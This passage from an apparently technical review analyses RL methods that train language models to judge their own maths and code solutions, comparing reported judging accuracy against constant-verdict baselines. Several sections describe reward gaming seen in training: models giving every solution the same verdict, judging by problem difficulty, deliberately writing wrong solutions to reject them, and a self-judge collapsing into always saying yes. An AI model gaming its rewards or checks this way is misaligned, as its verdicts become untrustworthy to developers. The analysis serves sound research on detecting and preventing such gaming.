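Zhang and colleagues compared their models' judging accuracy with that of the base models and other companies' models, but not with that of the solve-only models. On MATH500, the 7B model judged its own solutions with 87.2% accuracy, and the base model judged the same solutions with 73.2% accuracy. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model judged its own solutions with 56.7% accuracy, compared with 38.0% for its base model. Solve-only RL might have produced some of these improvements.

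These accuracies should also be compared with those of a judge that gives every solution the same verdict. The 7B model solved 83.6% of MATH500, so accepting every solution would have scored 83.6%. The 1.5B model solved 43.0% of AIME 2024, so rejecting every solution would have scored about 57%, no worse than the trained judge.

The MATH500 figures allow a closer look, because the team also reported an F1 score of 92.83%. Treating "correct" as the positive class, F1 is

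2A / (2A + E)

where A is the number of right solutions accepted and E is the number of wrong verdicts. An accuracy of 87.2% on 500 solutions means E = 64, and the F1 score then gives A = 414. The remaining 22 right verdicts must be rejections of wrong solutions. If the model was judging the same solutions that gave it 83.6%, then 418 were right and 82 were wrong. It caught 22 of the 82, a catch rate of 27%, and wrongly rejected 4 of the 418, a false-alarm rate of 1%. So this judge is informative and rarely spoils a right answer, but it accepts almost three quarters of the wrong ones.

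By the same calculation, GPT-4o caught 24 of the 82 errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 33, so these larger models also missed most of them.

### One verdict on every solution

In *From Solving to Verifying*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use fewer verdicts per solution. Their model writes 8 solutions to a problem, then gives each a single verdict of pass or fail. A right verdict earns a reward of 1, a wrong one −1, and a missing one −1.5. The training objective weights the verdicts at 0.2 and the solutions at 1. The team says adjusting the verdict weight is a way to study how much verification to include, but reports results only for 0.2.

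With one verdict per solution, GRPO compares verdicts on different solutions to the same problem, rather than several verdicts on the same solution. A model that gives every solution the same verdict can therefore still learn from the comparison. Suppose 6 of the 8 solutions are right and the model passes all 8. Six verdicts earn 1 and two earn −1, so the advantages are +0.58 for the six and −1.73 for the two. The update makes the model more likely to pass the right solutions and less likely to pass the wrong ones.

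However, the comparison is less fair for individual verdicts, because a verdict on a solution with an obvious error is compared with one on a solution with a subtle error. The team calls the resulting advantage a loose estimate.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 6,000 problems and tested it on four benchmarks. Solving accuracy was 28.1% before RL, 38.4% after solve-only RL and 38.5% after RL that also included verdicts. Judging accuracy under the same three conditions was 16.2%, 32.9% and 37.1%. Nearly all of the judging gain from adding verdicts came from AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 25% to 40%, a difference of six problems. The average gain on the other three benchmarks was 0.7 points.

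The judging scores themselves are a bigger problem than the size of the gain. Random guessing would have scored 50%, passing every solution would have scored 38.5% (the model's own solving accuracy), and failing every solution would have scored 61.5%. The model solved 63.2% of MATH problems and judged 60.7% of solutions correctly. On the Minerva benchmark, it solved 18.8% and judged 19.9% correctly. A model that passed nearly every solution would get similar scores, although missing verdicts could also have lowered them. Either way, the scores are poor evidence that the model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

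### Using verdicts to choose among answers

A model that can judge its own solutions doesn't have to solve every problem on the first attempt. A common method, majority voting, samples several solutions and takes the most frequent final answer. Giving more weight to solutions that the model judges correct can refine the vote.

Liu and colleagues multiply the number of solutions that reach an answer by a smoothed version of the share that the model accepts. If n solutions reach the answer and the model accepts a of them, the weight is

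n × (a + 2) / (n + 4)

Suppose a model writes 8 solutions to 17 × 24. It rejects the five that give 398 and accepts the three that give 408. The weights are 5 × 2/9 = 1.11 for 398 and 3 × 5/7 = 2.14 for 408, so the weighted vote selects 408 even though most of the solutions give 398.

With 4 solutions, the smoothing is so strong that verdicts can only break ties. If three solutions end in the wrong answer, 398, and one in the right answer, 408, perfect verdicts give 398 a score of 3 × 2/7 = 0.86 and 408 a score of 1 × 3/5 = 0.6. Even a wrong answer with two votes beats an accepted answer with one, by 0.67 to 0.6. Verdicts still added 1.9 points to majority voting in the 7B model and 0.2 in the 3B model. With 8 solutions and weighted voting, the 7B RISE model scored 49.8% and the solve-only model 48.3%, though some of that difference comes from better solutions.

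Zhang and colleagues use the probability the model gives to the word "yes" instead of a hard verdict. Each solution counts as 1 + αs votes, where s is that probability and α is a constant. With 16 solutions per problem and α = 1, their 7B model's accuracy rose from 48.3% under majority voting to 49.2%. They set α to 0.1 for the 1.5B model because its verdicts were less reliable, and its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.4%.

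The larger gain is strange because, here too, the verdicts can only break ties. At α = 0.1, a solution counts for between 1 and 1.1 votes, so an answer that trails by one vote would need more than 10 supporters to overtake the leader. Among 16 solutions, a trailing answer has at most 7. The verdicts can also only break ties at α = 0.03, so the two settings should choose the same answers from the same solutions and verdicts. Yet the team reports 92.6% on MATH500 for α = 0.03 and 93.6% for α = 0.1. The most likely explanation is that each setting used a new set of samples, which would mean that differences of about a point can arise by chance. Even if ties are common on hard problems, breaking them probably does not account for the whole gain.

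The same paper gives a reason to train a model as its own judge. When an external scoring model with 8 billion parameters picked the best of 16 solutions, it did worse than majority voting on every benchmark. Its scores correlated with correctness at 0.42 on solutions from a standard Qwen mathematics model and at 0.38 on solutions from the team's trained 7B model. The team concludes that RL had moved the model's solutions away from the kind the external judge had learned to score. However, picking a single solution is riskier than weighting votes by score, so the comparison exaggerates the external judge's weakness.

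Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, designed their training for this kind of voting from the start. After each solution that the model writes during RL, they add the question "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No" and train the model to give the right answer by imitation rather than RL. They repeat examples of whichever is rarer, right or wrong solutions, so that both have equal influence. The model learns to answer without first writing any analysis, and the probability of "Yes" becomes the solution's weight in the vote.

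On MATH500, with 512 solutions per problem, a 1.5B model trained this way was 4% more accurate than the model trained only to solve problems, which judged its solutions with the same prompt. It could match that model's accuracy with as little as 1/32 of the samples. On physics questions from GPQA, a science test outside the training subject, the improvement was more than 10%.

Sareen and colleagues also provide the cleanest measurement of judging among these methods, because they tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, where always giving the same verdict scores 50%. As they raised the weight of the verdict objective, judging accuracy rose from about 50% to about 80%, so the model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

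With GRPO, this improvement came with a drop in solving accuracy from about 54% to about 35% over the same range of weights. With leave-one-out PPO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group, solving accuracy peaked at an intermediate weight and declined only slightly at higher weights. At the intermediate weight, the model also had higher single-attempt accuracy than the solve-only model.

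The trained judge also helped with solutions from a weaker solver. Sareen and colleagues used it to weight votes among solutions from the base model, which solved 34.1% of problems in one attempt, compared with 58.6% for the trained model. Weighted voting beat majority voting by 5%, and with enough samples the base model came close to the trained one. A good judge could help almost as much as a better solver if a developer can generate many samples.

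### What the verdicts cost

With N problems, k solutions to each and m verdicts on every solution, the model has to write Nk solutions and Nkm verdicts, or

Nk(1 + m)

texts in total. If RISE asked for 8 verdicts on every solution, each step would need 1,024 × 8 × 9 = 73,728 texts, nine times as many as solve-only RL. It avoids this by judging only a small sample.

| Method | Solutions judged | Verdicts on each | Texts written, relative to solve-only RL |
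|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, main experiment | 128 of 8,192 | 8 | 1.125 |
| RISE, 100% verdict share | 1,024 of 8,192 | 8 | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues | All | 1 | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A sample of recent ones | 8 | 1 (verdict prompts replace solve prompts) |
| Sareen and colleagues | All | None written | 1 |

Verdicts are usually shorter than solutions, so these ratios overstate the extra work. Zhang and colleagues' 7B model used 24% as many tokens for a verdict as for a solution, and their 1.5B model used 35%. At 24%, judging every solution once would add about a quarter to the text the model writes, plus the smaller amount of computation needed to read each solution again. Sareen and colleagues' model doesn't write verdicts during training, but it still has to process each solution again for the extra objective.

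Whether the comparisons with solve-only RL are fair depends on what they are meant to show. A developer with a fixed budget wants both models to use the same compute. Someone who wants to know whether practice at judging helps solving also needs both models to have the same practice at solving. In RISE, the solve-only models wrote as many solutions as the models that also learned to judge, but they had less total training. The compute used for verdicts could have trained the solve-only models for up to 12 steps beyond their 96. RISE's gains in solving were small enough that those extra steps might have closed the gap.

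Wang and colleagues' model wrote twice as many texts as its solve-only counterpart but scored only 0.1 points higher at solving, so the verdicts brought no visible improvement that the extra compute might explain. Zhang and colleagues describe their training compute as comparable to that of other RL methods. Because verdict prompts replaced some solve prompts, their models probably had less practice at solving than the solve-only models, which makes the 1.5B model's gain more impressive. Sareen and colleagues gave every method the same training time on the same hardware, which is the closest of the four comparisons to what a developer would want to know.

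Unequal compute matters much less for the judging results, because twelve more training steps on solving problems would be unlikely to teach a RISE comparison model a rating scale it had never seen.

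## What a reward for correct verdicts teaches

A model can earn a reward for correct verdicts without checking anything. If 97% of the solutions it judges are wrong, it can answer "incorrect" every time and be right 97% of the time. A judging score therefore means little without a comparison to the best score a model could get by always giving the same verdict.

### Judging without reading the solution

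The baseline in the table below is a new calculation from the solving scores that Liu and colleagues published for RISE. If a model solves a share p of a benchmark, accepting all of its solutions scores p and rejecting them all scores 1 − p. The "constant" columns show the higher of these two scores for each benchmark, in percent.

| Benchmark | 1.5B: constant | 1.5B: RISE | 3B: constant | 3B: RISE | 7B: constant | 7B: RISE |
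|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 75.9 | 64.3 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 83.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 57.5 | 74.4 | 55.9 | 72.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2 | 74.9 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 97.1 | 85.0 | 92.1 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Minerva | 82.8 | 66.0 | 73.8 | 56.1 | 65.4 | 48.6 |
| Average | 77.4 | 74.5 | 72.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 69.2 |

On average, the RISE models judged solutions about as accurately as a model that rates every solution −0.5 without reading it. That model's true accuracy is somewhat lower than this comparison assumes, because solutions without a boxed answer score −1. Such solutions are probably rare after RL that penalized them.

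The baseline also assumes that the model picks the better verdict for each benchmark. A model that rejected every solution on all five benchmarks would average 75.6%, 66.5% and 57.1% at the three sizes, and the two larger RISE models clearly beat that. But AIME problems look harder than MATH problems, so a model could learn to reject solutions to hard-looking problems and accept the rest without checking them.

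The MATH500 scores are better evidence. With catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, judging accuracy is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

A model can be more accurate than the better constant verdict (calling every solution right or calling every solution wrong) only if it flags a larger share of wrong solutions than of right ones. All three RISE models beat that baseline on MATH500, by 9 to 21 points, so they flagged wrong solutions at a higher rate than right ones there.

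Accuracy on AIME barely measures false alarms, meaning correct solutions that the model rejects. The 1.5B model solved 2.9% of AIME problems and judged 85.0% of its solutions correctly. It would get the same accuracy by accepting every correct solution and catching 85% of the wrong ones, or by rejecting every correct solution and catching 88% of the wrong ones.

Reporting the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately reveals a model that always gives the same verdict, and so does a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. But even together they can miss a model that judges solutions by the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a test has ten solutions to an easy problem, nine of them right, and ten to a hard problem, one of them right, so that half of the 20 solutions are right. A model can accept every solution to the easy problem and reject every solution to the hard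 one without reading any of them, and it will still get 18 of 20 verdicts right, with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The remedy is to balance each problem separately. If the test includes one right and one wrong solution to every problem, verdicts that depend only on the problem are right exactly half the time.

### Training on mostly wrong solutions

Unbalanced data distorts training as well as testing. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a separate judge on solutions of which about 75% were wrong. The judge soon labeled nearly every solution wrong. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem.

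*CoVerRL* (2026) describes the same collapse in training without an answer key, where the most common answer to a problem serves as the label. The model ended up accepting almost no right answers and rejecting nearly 100% of wrong ones. According to the paper, solutions that reach the majority answer resemble each other, while wrong ones vary much more, so the model gets more varied practice at rejecting. The paper's method uses equal numbers of each kind and avoids the collapse, but it also replaces PPO with GRPO, so the balance may not be the only reason.

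Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, work out why the share of wrong solutions matters. Let p be the share of shown solutions that are right, P₁ the chance that the model accepts a right one, and P₂ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If a right verdict earns 0.7, the expected reward is

0.7 × (pP₁ + (1 − p)P₂)

The analysis assumes that over a few training steps, the model can raise P₁, its chance of accepting a correct solution, only by lowering P₂, its chance of rejecting an incorrect one, by the same amount. Raising P₁ by a small amount then changes the average reward by 0.7 × (2p − 1) times that amount, where p is the fraction of solutions that are correct. The change is negative whenever p is below one half. In the 7B run, the model solved about 10% of the training problems early on and 45% late, so the reward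 favored rejection throughout. At 10%, always rejecting earns 0.63 on average and always accepting earns 0.07.

Since GRPO learns nothing from identical verdicts on one solution, developers have to prevent this collapse and can't count on training to undo it.

With balanced data, a verdict reward can teach a model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. *Critique to Verify* tested its judge by using its verdicts to weight votes among 16 solutions to each problem. A judge that gave every solution the same verdict would leave the majority vote unchanged. In the 1.5B experiment, majority voting scored 55.7% over five benchmarks. Weighting the votes with a judge that had only imitated written critiques gave 55.5%, and RL on balanced verdicts raised this to 58.2%. The 7B judge improved less on majority voting, from 61.8% to 63.0%.

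### One right and one wrong solution per problem

GC-RL (for generation and critique), a method proposed by Yang, Wang and colleagues, balances the right and wrong solutions it keeps for critique from each problem. At each training step, the model writes five solutions to each problem. If all five are right or all are wrong, a filter discards them. Otherwise, it picks one right and one wrong solution at random and caches both. The model then writes five critiques of each solution drawn from the cache, and a single update uses both the new solutions and the critiques.

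The filter also limits the number of critiques to ten per problem. Without it, five critiques of each of the five solutions would make 25.

A correct solution earns a reward of 1, and a critique earns 0.7 if its final verdict is correct, whatever reasons it gives. The paper describes calculating GRPO advantages over groups that contain both solutions and critiques, so the size of the verdict reward matters, which it does not in Zhang and colleagues' method.

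Before RL, the team fine-tuned each model on 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5, because the base models often failed to give a verdict in the required format. RL then used about 16,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, the team trained one model with RL on solving alone and another with RL on critiquing alone, using a balanced set of stored solutions for the critiques.

To test how well models judge solutions, the team collected solutions to five benchmarks from three other Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and kept one right and one wrong solution per problem. A model that always gives the same verdict, or guesses from a problem's difficulty, would therefore score 50%. But the largest model must have written more of the right solutions and the smallest more of the wrong ones, so a model could probably score above 50% by recognizing which solutions came from the stronger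 model. The test also measures how well a model judges other models' work, not its own.

The table shows average accuracy over the five benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Solving: before RL | Critiques only | Solve-only RL | GC-RL | Judging: critiques only | GC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 43.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
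| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.3 | 20.1 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 74.9 |

All of the trained models judged better than chance, but the smallest beat chance by less than 10 points. RISE's 1.5B model scored 74.5% on its own solutions, which weren't evenly split between correct and incorrect. The two models were trained differently and judged different solutions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference in solutions probably explains much of the gap.

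All five models judged better after GC-RL than after training on critiques alone, by 2.2 to 4.8 points. One plausible reason is that a model that solves more problems can recognize more wrong answers. The table has no judging scores for the models before RL or after solve-only RL, so it can't be used to work out how much the verdict reward itself added.

GC-RL also scored 2.2 to 2.8 points higher than solve-only RL at solving problems. It used the same problems but more compute, and the team notes that it converged more slowly.

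The team then tested the filter on the 7B model. Drawing solutions at random instead lowered judging accuracy from 78.6% to 74.9% and solving accuracy from 59.3% to 57.3%. The team also tried keeping the random solutions and changing the reward to 0.35/p for accepting a right solution and 0.35/(1 − p) for rejecting a wrong one, where p is the share of solutions that are right. If 10% are right, these rewards are 3.5 and 0.39, and always accepting and always rejecting both earn 0.35 on average. The new reward raised judging accuracy to 77.4% and solving accuracy to about 58.0%, both still lower than with the filter.

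The filter's remaining advantage in judging is 1.2 points and could be noise. It could also come from balancing right and wrong solutions within each problem, which the reweighted reward doesn't do because it uses the overall share of right solutions. A model that accepts solutions to easy problems and rejects those to hard ones would still earn more than a model that always gives the same verdict under reweighting, but not under the filter.

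### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Even on balanced data, a model that guesses earns the verdict reward half the time. Suppose a model can properly judge a share g of the solutions and guesses on the rest. Of its right verdicts, the share with sound reasons behind them is

g / (g + (1 − g)/2)

At g = 0.5 this is two thirds, so one in three rewarded critiques is a lucky guess. At g = 0.2 it is one third, so two in three rewarded critiques are lucky guesses.

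*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example from a model without verifier training. In its feedback, the model says that an elapsed time of 140 hours is wrong, recalculates it as 140 hours, and concludes that the final answer is correct. Yet its verdict is "incorrect", which is the right verdict. A reward based on the verdict alone would score this critique the same as one that found the real error.

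The judge in *Critique to Verify* learned to imitate critiques, some of which also gave faulty reasons. A 7B model wrote these critiques with access to the reference solution, and the team kept only those with correct verdicts. People checked 30 critiques from each of two sets and found 20% and 23% inaccurate. The samples are small, but access to the reference solution should have made these critiques better than those a model writes on its own.

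A reward for correct verdicts can also reward empty critiques, which Yang, Wang and colleagues call reward noise. This noise should slow learning more than misdirect it, as long as the data is balanced between right and wrong solutions. An empty complaint such as "the reasoning is flawed" earns the reward on a wrong solution and loses it on a right one, so it gains nothing on average, while a critique that finds real errors continues to earn it. If most of the solutions are wrong, the empty complaint is rewarded more often than not, and training reinforces it. The team also added a reward for critiques that led to a correct revision, which improved both judging and solving on MATH500.

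### Paying more for one verdict than the other

A developer can make a model stricter or more lenient by paying different amounts for the two kinds of right verdict. Suppose the model thinks a solution is right with probability q. If accepting a right solution earns a and rejecting a wrong one earns b, accepting has the higher expected reward when

q > b / (a + b)

When correct acceptances and correct rejections earn equal rewards, a model maximizes its expected reward by accepting a solution only if the probability that it is correct exceeds 0.5. The GC-RL team also tried a reward of 0.6 for correct acceptances and 0.8 for correct rejections, which raises this threshold to 0.57, and then swapped the two rewards, which lowers it to 0.43.

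The 7B model changed as the formula predicts. A larger reward for rejections raised its precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and lowered its recall, the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A larger reward for acceptances had the opposite effect. Recall is one minus the false-alarm rate, so when the model judged more strictly, it also rejected more correct solutions.

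Changing the rewards this way moves the threshold but doesn't necessarily make the model better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The best threshold depends on what happens after the verdict. A model that solves 90% of problems and often ruins correct answers when they are wrongly flagged needs a lenient judge. If the verdict decides whether to show an answer to a user who can't check it, a strict judge may be better.

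### Writing solutions that are easy to reject

Balanced verdicts can still fail if the model's own solutions change during training. When Yang, Wang and colleagues rewarded the 7B model only for verdicts and took the solutions from the current model, it began to write wrong solutions and label them all wrong. Stored solutions worked much better in this setting, but fresh ones worked better when the model was also rewarded for solving problems.

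The team suggests that the model found a shortcut, since writing a wrong solution is easy and so is rejecting it. That explains why the pattern earns reward, but not how training produced it. Only the critiques entered the update, so no solution received credit for the verdict that followed it. The pattern more likely arose through the shared weights. Training on verdicts also changes how the model solves problems, and with no reward for solving, nothing reverses a decline. As more solutions are wrong, "wrong" is more often the correct verdict, so training reinforces it. A filter that kept one right and one wrong solution per problem should have broken this loop, because a constant verdict would then be correct only half the time.

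Despite the danger, training can still reward only verdicts on a model's own solutions. Chen and colleagues also do this in their verification-only training, but they fill each batch with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

Singh and colleagues describe a similar collapse in V1, even though V1 also rewards solving. For this reason, they leave out pairs of two wrong programs. The model then gets no verdict reward from a problem if every program for it fails, so if the model gets worse at solving, it has fewer chances to earn verdict rewards.

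V1's rule is looser than GC-RL's filter because it allows pairs in which both programs are correct. Giving both programs the top score earns the full reward on these pairs and half the reward on mixed pairs, where only one program is correct. Giving both the lowest score earns nothing when both are correct and half the reward on mixed pairs. The rule therefore favors accepting everything over rejecting everything, and the reward for accepting everything grows as the model improves and more pairs contain two correct programs.

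That habit doesn't help in V1's final test, because a model that gives every program the same score can only choose among them at random. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 24,000 coding problems. Solve-only RL used eight solutions per problem, while V1 used four solutions and four verdicts. The table shows V1's advantage in percentage points.

| Benchmark | First-attempt accuracy, compared with solve-only RL | Best of 16 programs, compared with training to score one program at a time |
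|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | +2.9 | +6.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | +2.7 | +6.8 |
| CodeContests | +8.7 | +7.3 |

Each model in the last column chooses in its own way, so the comparison combines the effects of pairwise training and pairwise comparison at test time. The team had already found that pairwise comparison helps without special training. When the solve-only model also chose by pairwise comparison, V1 led by 3.6 points on one version of LiveCodeBench. V1 already led by almost 3 points on first attempts, so better programs could account for most of that lead, and the verdict reward may have added little to the model's ability to choose.

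### Solution and verdict in one output

FABSVer has the model write a solution and a verdict in a single output, and one reward covers both. This gives the model a more direct way to game the reward. If the reward depended only on the verdict, the model could write a wrong answer, reject it and get the full reward, and training would reinforce the wrong answer along with the verdict.

Pan and colleagues remove the incentive to write wrong answers on purpose by giving a reward of 1 or 0.5 for a right answer, depending on the verdict, and only 0.25 or 0 for a wrong one. A model that deliberately writes a wrong answer and then rejects it gets 0.25. If it makes a genuine attempt and then rejects its answer, it gets at least as much, and more if the answer is right.

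Constant verdicts can still pay. If the model solves a share p of problems, the average rewards are:

- always "Correct": p
- always "Incorrect": 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.25p

Accepting every answer and rejecting every answer earn the same reward when the model solves a third of the problems (p = 1/3). Below that, rejecting everything earns more, and above it, accepting everything does. At p = 0.2, rejecting earns 0.3 and accepting earns 0.2. At p = 0.6, rejecting earns 0.4 and accepting earns 0.6. The same arithmetic applies to each problem, so a model can also increase its reward by rejecting its answers to problems it rarely solves and accepting the others, without checking any of them.

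Early in training, Pan and colleagues' models called nearly all of their answers correct, so the share of right verdicts rose with the share of right answers. The team calls this effect free-riding. Later, solving improved more slowly and the models began to reject some of their wrong answers. According to the team, the models had to learn this once solving stopped increasing their reward.

From the start, however, the reward gave 0.25 for rejecting a wrong answer. Solving probably dominated at first because turning a wrong answer into a right one can earn up to a full point. The reward doesn't fully explain the free-riding either. The free-riding appeared at all three model sizes, even though the smallest model probably solved fewer than a third of the training problems at the start, when it would have earned more by rejecting everything. That model may already have had a habit of calling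 its own answers correct before RL.

FABSVer's final models judged their own solutions with 79.8%, 77.0% and 73.7% accuracy at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The best constant verdicts, calculated in the same way as for RISE, average 76.1%, 73.1% and 68.1%. FABSVer's models beat them at every size, by 3.7 to 5.6 points, but RISE's models do not. On MATH500 the FABSVer models beat the constant verdict by 24.2, 17.7 and 10.9 points, but on Minerva all three fall about 17 to 20 points below it. The 7B model solved 35.4% of Minerva and judged 47.5% of its solutions correctly. If it accepted nearly all of its right answers, it caught only about a fifth of the wrong ones.

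FABSVer also solved more problems than RISE, by 2.2, 0.4 and 1.2 points, and used 51% to 71% of RISE's GPU hours. But the two methods differed in more than the single output. FABSVer used GRPO instead of PPO, and its training settings imply about 1.09 million solutions per model, compared with RISE's 786,000. The team also fine-tuned the two smaller models on correct answers from the 7B model before RL.

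Pan and colleagues' training also differed in the penalty that keeps a model close to a frozen copy of itself during RL. Every four passes through the data, they replaced the frozen copy with the current model, which let the model change more during training. Without these replacements, the 3B and 7B models solved slightly fewer problems than RISE's, and the 3B model's judging accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.8%, below both RISE's accuracy and that of always giving the same verdict. So at these two sizes, the single output saved compute but doesn't by itself explain why their models solved more problems.

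### When the verdict becomes the reward

All of these methods grade the verdict against an outside label, usually the true answer or a set of tests, so the model earns less for accepting a wrong solution than for rejecting it. If the model's verdict instead sets the reward for its own answer, the model earns the most by accepting everything.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this in instruction-following, where many tasks have no single right answer. Another model turns each prompt into a checklist, and the model in training answers yes or no to every item. The reward is based on the share of items that pass. If a prompt asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that breaks only the last rule might pass two of three items and earn 2/3, but a judge that answers yes to every item would give it 1.

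Without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark that checks such instructions with fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. The team calls this "always-yes collapse" and gives two reasons. The model tends to be overconfident about the kind of response it writes. The writer and the judge also share weights, so an update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient instead of improving the responses.

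A run with a separate judge supports the second reason. When the starting model served as the judge and was not updated during training, IFEval accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. This weak judge neither improved accuracy nor caused a collapse. With a stronger separate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose to 85.0% after 500 steps.

To stabilize the shared model, Dash and colleagues went back to training the judge on verdicts checked against known labels, and they penalized "yes" answers on responses that had failed at least one item. With the better of two penalty strengths, accuracy reached 75.6%. Adding recent responses, labelled by the model's own repeated votes, raised it to 76.3%, and increasing the votes per item from three to eight raised it to 77.0%. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't establish that the safeguards would keep the model stable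 for the 400 steps over which it collapsed without them.

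## Whether practice at judging improves solving

Developers who add verdict tasks to reasoning RL usually hope for a better solver as well as a better judge. When they train on solving and judging together, the gains in solving are mostly small, from almost nothing in *From Solving to Verifying* to between 2 and 3 points in GC-RL. A more direct test is to use verification-only training, which rewards a model only for its verdicts, and then measure how well the model solves problems.

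### The argument for transfer

The hope that practice at judging will improve solving depends on three premises. Judging a solution has to use the knowledge that solving needs, the model has to use the same weights for both tasks, and training on the verdict reward has to improve that knowledge rather than change something easier to change.

To reject the step 17 × 4 = 58 in a solution, a model can work out that the product is 68, which it would also need to know to solve the problem itself. But it can often judge correctly with much less work, by checking the last digit or guessing from the problem's difficulty, and neither habit helps it find the answer.

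A model might also judge by solving the problem again and comparing answers. Verdict training would then be practice at solving, but with a weaker signal. Suppose the shown solution correctly gives the answer 408. If the model gets 408, it accepts the solution and earns the reward, but if it gets 418, it rejects the solution and earns nothing. If the shown solution wrongly gives 398 instead, the model rejects it and earns the reward whether it gets 408 or 418. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the model would learn nothing about solving from about half of the prompts.

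Training a model on verdicts will almost certainly affect how it solves problems, because both tasks use the same weights, but the effect can be harmful. In the GRPO runs of Sareen and colleagues, solving accuracy fell by about 19 points as the weight on the verdict objective increased. Training on solving doesn't always improve judging either, since solve-only RL made one of Chen and colleagues' three models a worse judge.

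The third premise is the weakest. Training can increase the verdict reward by shifting the model's threshold for acceptance or correcting its output format, without improving its mathematics. Even a rise in solving accuracy wouldn't prove that the model had learned mathematics from judging, because RL can also bring out abilities that a model already has. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning RL improved models even with spurious rewards.

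### Rewarding only verdicts

Chen and colleagues trained three of Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At each step of verification-only training, the model writes 8 solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program marks all 1,024. The team removes malformed and overlong outputs, then filters and balances the rest as described earlier, leaving 128 solutions. The model then writes 8 verdicts on each, and only these verdicts are used to update it.

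Solve-only RL also used 128 prompts with 8 outputs each, and both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps. Both models thus learned from the same number of outputs, but the verdict runs took more compute because the model also had to write the solutions it judged. Right and wrong solutions were balanced across the whole batch, not within each problem, so a model could still earn some of the reward by guessing from a problem's difficulty.

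The team also tried three ways of combining the two tasks. Mixed training, which follows Zhang and colleagues, includes both tasks in every training step. The verdicts-first schedule has 400 steps of verdicts, then 600 of solving. The alternating schedule adds a verdict phase after every few solving steps, using solutions from the solving phase just before it. The table shows average solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

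| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve-only RL | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Verdicts only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Mixed | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Verdicts first, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Models rewarded only for judging solutions solved problems about as well as models rewarded only for solving them. The smallest model did better after verdict training on all six benchmarks. Compared with solve-only RL, verdict training raised the 7B model's score by 3.8 points on MATH500 but lowered it by 5.6 on AMC 2023 and 6.4 on AIME 2025.

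Verdict training also improved judging. On solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the three models reached 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%, or 16.4, 10.5 and 0.7 points higher than after solve-only RL. At 7B, solving practice improved judging almost as much as verdict training did, contrary to the paper's argument that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to judge.

These judging scores should also be compared with the score of a judge that always gives the same verdict. *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model whose solutions were judged solves 94.0% of MATH500, 54.1% of AIME 2024 and 38.7% of AIME 2025. A judge that accepted every solution would therefore average 62% over those three benchmarks, about what the trained 1.5B model scored over the whole test set. The comparison is rough because the mix of benchmarks differs, but it suggests that the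 smallest model was still a poor judge after training.

### Where these models started

Equal scores after training could mean that both kinds of training helped, or that neither did much. The main results don't include the untrained models' scores, so those have to come from elsewhere.

Chen, Ma and colleagues measured the 7B model at 78.6% on MATH500 before any extra training. Chen and colleagues report 70.9% after solve-only RL and 74.7% after verdict training. If these scores are directly comparable, 1,000 steps of either kind of training made the model worse on this benchmark. The two teams used the same sampling settings, but differences in prompts or answer checking could account for some of the gap.

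Chen and colleagues' solve-only baseline scored 70.9% on MATH500, which looks low compared with the result in Yang and colleagues' GC-RL, which used nearly the same training problems. Solve-only RL in that paper raised the 7B base model, a weaker starting point, from 55.6% to 75.4%. On the other three benchmarks that the two papers share, however, Chen and colleagues' solve-only model scored 0.7 to 5.3 points higher than Yang and colleagues'.

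In the paper, the 1.5B model's majority-vote score, averaged over MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva, is 29.6% before training, 31.1% after solve-only RL and 32.4% after verdict training. Majority voting probably understates both gains, since a model that becomes more consistent does better on first attempts even if its most common answers stay the same. The model's solving accuracy also improves over the course of verdict training. Verdict training therefore probably made this smallest model a somewhat better solver, but the evidence that either kind of training helped the 7B model is much weaker.

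### Combining the two tasks

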